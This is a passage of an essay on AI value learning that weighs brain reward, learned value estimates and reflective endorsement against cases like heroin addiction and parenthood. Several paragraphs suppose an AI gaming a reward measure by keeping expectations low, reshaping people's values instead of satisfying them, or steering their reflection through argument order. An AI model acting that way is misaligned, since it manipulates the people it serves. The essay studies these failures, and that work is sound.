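The two also disagreed about where the brain stores this learning. The commenter placed it in the actor, and said that if a person became addicted, their new desire for heroin would be there too. Herd thought both the actor and the critic would contain it, and the critic would probably change faster. He agreed that the actor controls a lot of behaviour, and that a habit may run without involving the critic until the action is over. But he argued that the critic is still in charge in an important sense, because it trained the actor and evaluates outcomes whenever people plan ahead.

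Neither offered evidence that could settle this. The question matters for an AI because a smoker may light a cigarette without thinking while rating cigarettes as bad. An AI that learned only from behaviour would count the habit as a preference, while one that could read the critic would not. Reading the critic would also miss whatever determines which consequences come to mind. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, similarly argues that neither the expected value of a person's actions nor the reward of the outcomes fully captures their values.

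### Heroin before and after addiction

The heroin objection depends on the drug being very rewarding for a person who has never tried it, which is true of some people. In *Substance use disorder risk assessment* (2024), 63.7% of people in treatment for addiction remembered feeling euphoria the first time they took an opioid, compared with 9.8% of a comparison group. The groups also differed in other ways. For example, more than half of the treatment group got their first opioid from someone other than a healthcare provider, compared with 16% of the comparison group. People who enjoyed their first dose were also probably more likely to continue, so the treatment group doesn't show how a typical person would react.

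Even people who become addicted to heroin often dislike it at first. *Dopamine D1 Receptor Gene Variation Modulates Opioid Dependence Risk* (2013) reports that 256 of 394 opioid-dependent people remembered their first use as not comfortable. Once dependent, only 53 of 396 reported no pleasure. So how rewarding heroin is for a person may not be fixed, because taking it changes the response.

Addiction can also separate pleasure from craving. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) review their theory that dopamine systems produce "wanting" for a drug but not the pleasure of taking it. In vulnerable people, repeated use makes these systems more sensitive, so the wanting grows but the pleasure does not. A 2026 review, *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, adds that on this theory the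 urges can last for years after a person stops taking the drug. The rise in reported pleasure among the opioid-dependent people seems to conflict with the theory, although relief from withdrawal may explain some of the rise. In *Drug Cues Trigger Corticolimbic Hyperreactivity in Heroin Users*, Huang and colleagues found that the brains of people with heroin use disorder responded more to drug cues and less to non-drug rewards.

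An AI that aimed at brain reward would have to choose between measuring pleasure and measuring craving. It would need recordings of the person's brain or body during many experiences, and would have to know which signals were rewards. Dopamine would be a misleading signal, because the dopamine response to a reward depends on what the animal has recently received. Herd notes that four food pellets produce a large response in an animal that has never had more than four in the experiment, but only about 40% of that in an animal that has recently had ten.

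Suppose an AI treats this response as the reward and tries to maximize its total over ten days. If it serves four pellets every day, the response is 1 each day and the total is 10. If it serves ten pellets on the first day and four on each of the others, the total is only 1 + 9 × 0.4 = 4.6, although the animal eats 46 pellets instead of 40. The AI would therefore do best by keeping the animal's expectations low.

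Measuring reward perfectly would not solve the main problem. An AI that added up reward over a person's whole life might reject heroin because of the misery that usually follows. But it would have no such reason to reject a drug that gave lasting bliss without side effects, like the one the man in Byrnes's disarmament example refused. The AI would favor giving him the drug, and he would have good reason to object.

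### Treating reward as evidence

Brain reward can still be useful to an AI despite the heroin objection. Wentworth and David Lorell (2024), in *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, propose that people use reward signals as evidence about their values. They start from the everyday remark that something a person thought they wanted turned out to be disappointing. Someone who says this is correcting a belief about what they value, which suggests that people have such beliefs and can be wrong about them.

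Their main example is escamoles, a Mexican dish. A person tastes it for the first time, enjoys it and concludes that it is good. Then someone mentions that escamoles are ant larvae, and the person feels disgust and lowers their opinion. Next they learn that the dish is very healthy, which raises their opinion again without any reward signal, because they already value health. Finally they think about the disgust and decide that it mostly reflects an automatic aversion to putting insects in their mouth, so they partly disregard it.

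Statisticians call this last step explaining away. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the dish conflicts with the person's values and, independently, a 50% chance that the person has an inborn aversion to insects. A conflict always causes disgust, and the aversion alone causes it 80% of the time. Feeling disgust raises the probability of a conflict from 20% to 38%. If the person then becomes sure that they have the aversion, the probability falls to 24%, so the disgust is still evidence of a conflict, but much weaker evidence than before.

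In a follow-up, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell argue that these beliefs are about a person's values, which they define as whatever consistent set of valuations most compactly accounts for that person's reward signals. They compare the signals to a television showing an object that exists nowhere else. If half the screen turns blue, the viewer concludes that the television is broken, and someone who feels a drug rush should likewise conclude that something is interfering with their rewards. If the object gradually turns into a different one, then the object has changed. They count pregnancy and ageing as changes in values because a person's rewards then change consistently and for a long time. They acknowledge that human rewards might have no such compact account, in which case a sceptic about values would be right.

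#### Objections to the account

A commenter pointed out that some people who take a drug say it is wonderful and they want more, not that it has interfered with their rewards. In the commenter's view, whether a person treats the rush as a fault or a discovery depends largely on whether they like the idea of being someone who takes the drug. If so, calling the signal faulty doesn't explain why a person rejects the drug, because they may call it faulty only because they already reject it. This is a serious problem for an AI, which would have to decide which of a person's rewards to ignore.

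Another commenter suggested that people learn to recognise which changes in values are legitimate. Developing sexual desire at puberty is a legitimate change, for example, while developing a heroin addiction is not. Most people would agree about these two cases, but the suggestion doesn't include a rule that an AI could apply to new ones.

Someone else asked what would happen if a person lost all their reward signals and received a device for programming new ones. They would presumably use their existing values to decide what to program, so their values can't consist only in what the signals show. The reply compared reward to a database and people's remembered values to a temporary copy. An engineer may restore a lost database from the copy, but in normal operation the database is still the authority. This answers the question for normal operation, but it also implies that remembered values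 may be a better guide than reward in unusual cases, which matter most here.

One commenter thought it more illuminating to say that the salt-deficient rats always value keeping their bodies in balance than that they first dislike salt and later value it. The reply was that both descriptions are possible and the more compact one is correct. An AI that compared descriptions this way would need a long record of rewards in different bodily states, since a record from well-fed rats would show only that they dislike strong salt.

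### How well people predict what they will enjoy

An AI that aims at people's learned estimates will inherit their mistakes. Psychologists study some of these mistakes by asking people to predict how they will feel and then asking how they feel when the time comes.

Enjoyment of familiar food should be among the easiest to predict. Villinger, Wahl and colleagues (2020), in *Do We Know What We Enjoy?*, asked 73 people how much they expected to enjoy their meals over the next two weeks. The participants then rated a total of 2,898 meals as they finished them. The average forecast was 79.9 out of 100 and the average enjoyment was 80.8, so there was no general bias. But individual forecasts missed the rating of a meal by about 16 points on average. Much of this error is ordinary variation between meals. Given the spread in the ratings, even someone who knew their own average exactly would have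 missed a typical meal by roughly 10 points. People who generally cared less about food made larger errors, and their enjoyment also varied more.

People are also fairly good at predicting whether a day will be better or worse than usual. Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, followed 209 people for a week. On average, people overestimated their positive feelings for the next day by only 2 or 3 points out of 100. But when someone forecast 10 points more positive feeling than usual for them, they reported only about 2.6 points more that day. People were too gloomy about the week as a whole. They expected their negative feelings to average about 40, but their ratings averaged about 24.

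Errors like these are regular enough for an AI to correct. If a person expects tomorrow to be 20 points better than usual, a reasonable guess is that it will be about 5 points better. Estimates for things the person has never done are harder to correct, because there are no earlier forecasts and results to compare. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites evidence that people may build the value of new options from values they already have. Someone who has never eaten ant larvae might judge them by combining what they think of nuts, butter and insects. That estimate could be badly wrong, but tasting the larvae once would correct it.

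To learn these estimates, an AI would need a person's choices, their descriptions of what they want and perhaps their feelings when they imagine an outcome. In *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025), Wentworth says that people can find their values by noticing what feels "yummy" to imagine. A commenter replied that helping sick friends is one of their considered values, but taking groceries to a sick friend mostly feels annoying to imagine. Byrnes commented that what Wentworth calls values are closer to what most people call desires. An AI that relied on these feelings alone would probably undervalue duties and promises.

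An AI that followed a person's current value estimates could also fail by changing those estimates instead of satisfying them, since persuading someone to want what is readily available may be easier than giving them what they want now. Addiction is an extreme case. Wentworth accepts that drugs can overwrite a person's values, and says that people usually want to avoid this beforehand but have no particular reason to undo it afterwards, at least from their own point of view. The AI would then refuse to give someone heroin before they became addicted and supply it afterwards. Many people with an addiction want to stop, so the AI would also need to learn what they want to want.

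### Experiences that change the person

The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that people cannot predict what some experiences will be like. *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul, 2015) considers a couple who decide whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like for them. To choose rationally in this way, they have to give each outcome at least an approximate value, multiply it by its probability and pick the option with the highest total. Paul says they cannot do this because they cannot know what having their own child would be like before they have one.

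Paul compares them to Mary, the philosopher Frank Jackson's fictional neuroscientist, who knows all the science of colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Mary learns what seeing red is like only when she first sees something red, and until then she can't tell whether she will find it joyful or frightening. Paul calls such an experience *epistemically transformative*. Parenthood is usually *personally transformative* as well, meaning it changes a person's core preferences.

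Paul's conclusion covers only choices that people make by imagining what their lives would be like. It applies equally to people who stay childless because of how they imagine parenthood, and Paul does not say that having children is irrational. Paul also allows an exception if other values, such as the effect on the environment, outweigh the experience. Critics have still found the conclusion too strong. *My thoughts on L. A. Paul's "Transformative Experience"* (2025) repeats an earlier argument that people can make this decision rationally, and others have replied that parents' testimony can provide enough information.

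Mathony and Messerli (2022), in *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, tested Paul's claim with existing data. They reasoned that if transformative experiences are especially hard to imagine, people should be worse at predicting how happy they will be after them. They sorted earlier studies into those on transformative events, such as serious illness, and those on ordinary events, such as a football game. The average gap between predicted and actual happiness was almost the same in both groups:

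| | Studies | People | Average gap, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative events | 4 | 926 | 0.71 |
| Ordinary events | 44 | 4,104 | 0.70 |

This is evidence against the idea that people are unusually bad at predicting their happiness after life-changing events, but it comes from only four studies. Some researchers also think much of the gap comes from how the questionnaires work, which would make it a poor measure of imagination in either group. Happiness also may not be the right quantity for an AI to learn. Paul thinks people can reasonably value finding out what a new life is like, even if that life makes them less happy.

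An AI could also learn from thousands of parents, which one couple can't easily do. It doesn't need to know what parenthood feels like to estimate how people rate it. In a passage that Mathony and Messerli quote, Paul answers that other people's experience helps only if you know which similarities between you and them matter. A large enough dataset might reveal those similarities, but the AI could easily draw the wrong conclusion from it. Paul notes that parents tend to report lower well-being than comparable people without children, so an AI that went by average reported well-being would advise nearly everyone against having a child.

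#### Choosing for two different selves

Parenthood changes what people care about, and better data would not remove this difficulty. Suppose someone without children rates a childless life at 7 and life as a parent at 5, but would rate them at 4 and 9 after having a child. Whichever they choose, they will later think they were right.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew treats such a choice as a compromise between present and future selves. If the present self has a weight of w and the future self has the rest, having a child scores

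5w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 4w

Staying childless scores 7, because the person's ratings don't change. Having a child is therefore better if w is less than 0.5 and worse if w is greater. The calculation also assumes that a rating of 7 means the same thing before and after the change. The encyclopedia likens this problem to comparing the values of two different people.

If an AI gave all the weight to people's future selves, it could justify almost anything that made them approve of it afterwards. Someone who became addicted to heroin, for example, might rate the drug highly. Giving all the weight to the present self would prevent this, but it would also count against changes that people are often glad to have made.

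### What an AI would need to know about reflection

Reflective endorsement seems the best of the three targets for these cases, because it lets a person treat addiction and parenthood differently and give reasons for doing so. It is also the hardest to observe. Brains produce rewards and people make choices every day, but nobody has ever considered their whole life with full knowledge of the consequences, so the AI would have to predict the result of a process that has never taken place.

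The AI could start with partial versions of that process. It could tell people about likely consequences, let them talk to others who have made the same choice, wait, and ask again. For the unfamiliar food, it could suggest a small taste. For heroin, it could find out whether addicted people want to be addicted, and whether they give the same answer when they are not in withdrawal. It would also need to learn how each person settles conflicts among their reactions, as when someone decides to disregard their disgust at insects.

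Learning from people's reflection could go wrong if the AI influenced that reflection. An AI that chose the arguments, their order and when to stop could steer many people towards whatever it preferred. Changing the order is a useful check. If a person rejects parenthood after hearing the drawbacks last but welcomes it after hearing the benefits last, their view is not yet settled, and the AI should not treat either answer as final.

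Some researchers have proposed a much more ambitious version called *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Towards_Keeperhood says in *What Values May an AI Learn?* that this target might still work for an AI far more capable than people, but that it is complex and not a goal for the near term. One of Wentworth's commenters similarly expects to discover their own real values only after learning much more philosophy. Until then, they want to keep their options open and avoid doing anything that might turn out to be terrible.

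There may also be no single answer to discover. A discussion of *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence* rejects the idea that value learning means finding the one true description of what people want. A reader there compares value learning to research in a soft science, where researchers cautiously test and revise uncertain models. An AI that worked this way might conclude that a person's present and future selves really disagree about having a child. It could then explain the disagreement and leave the decision to the person.
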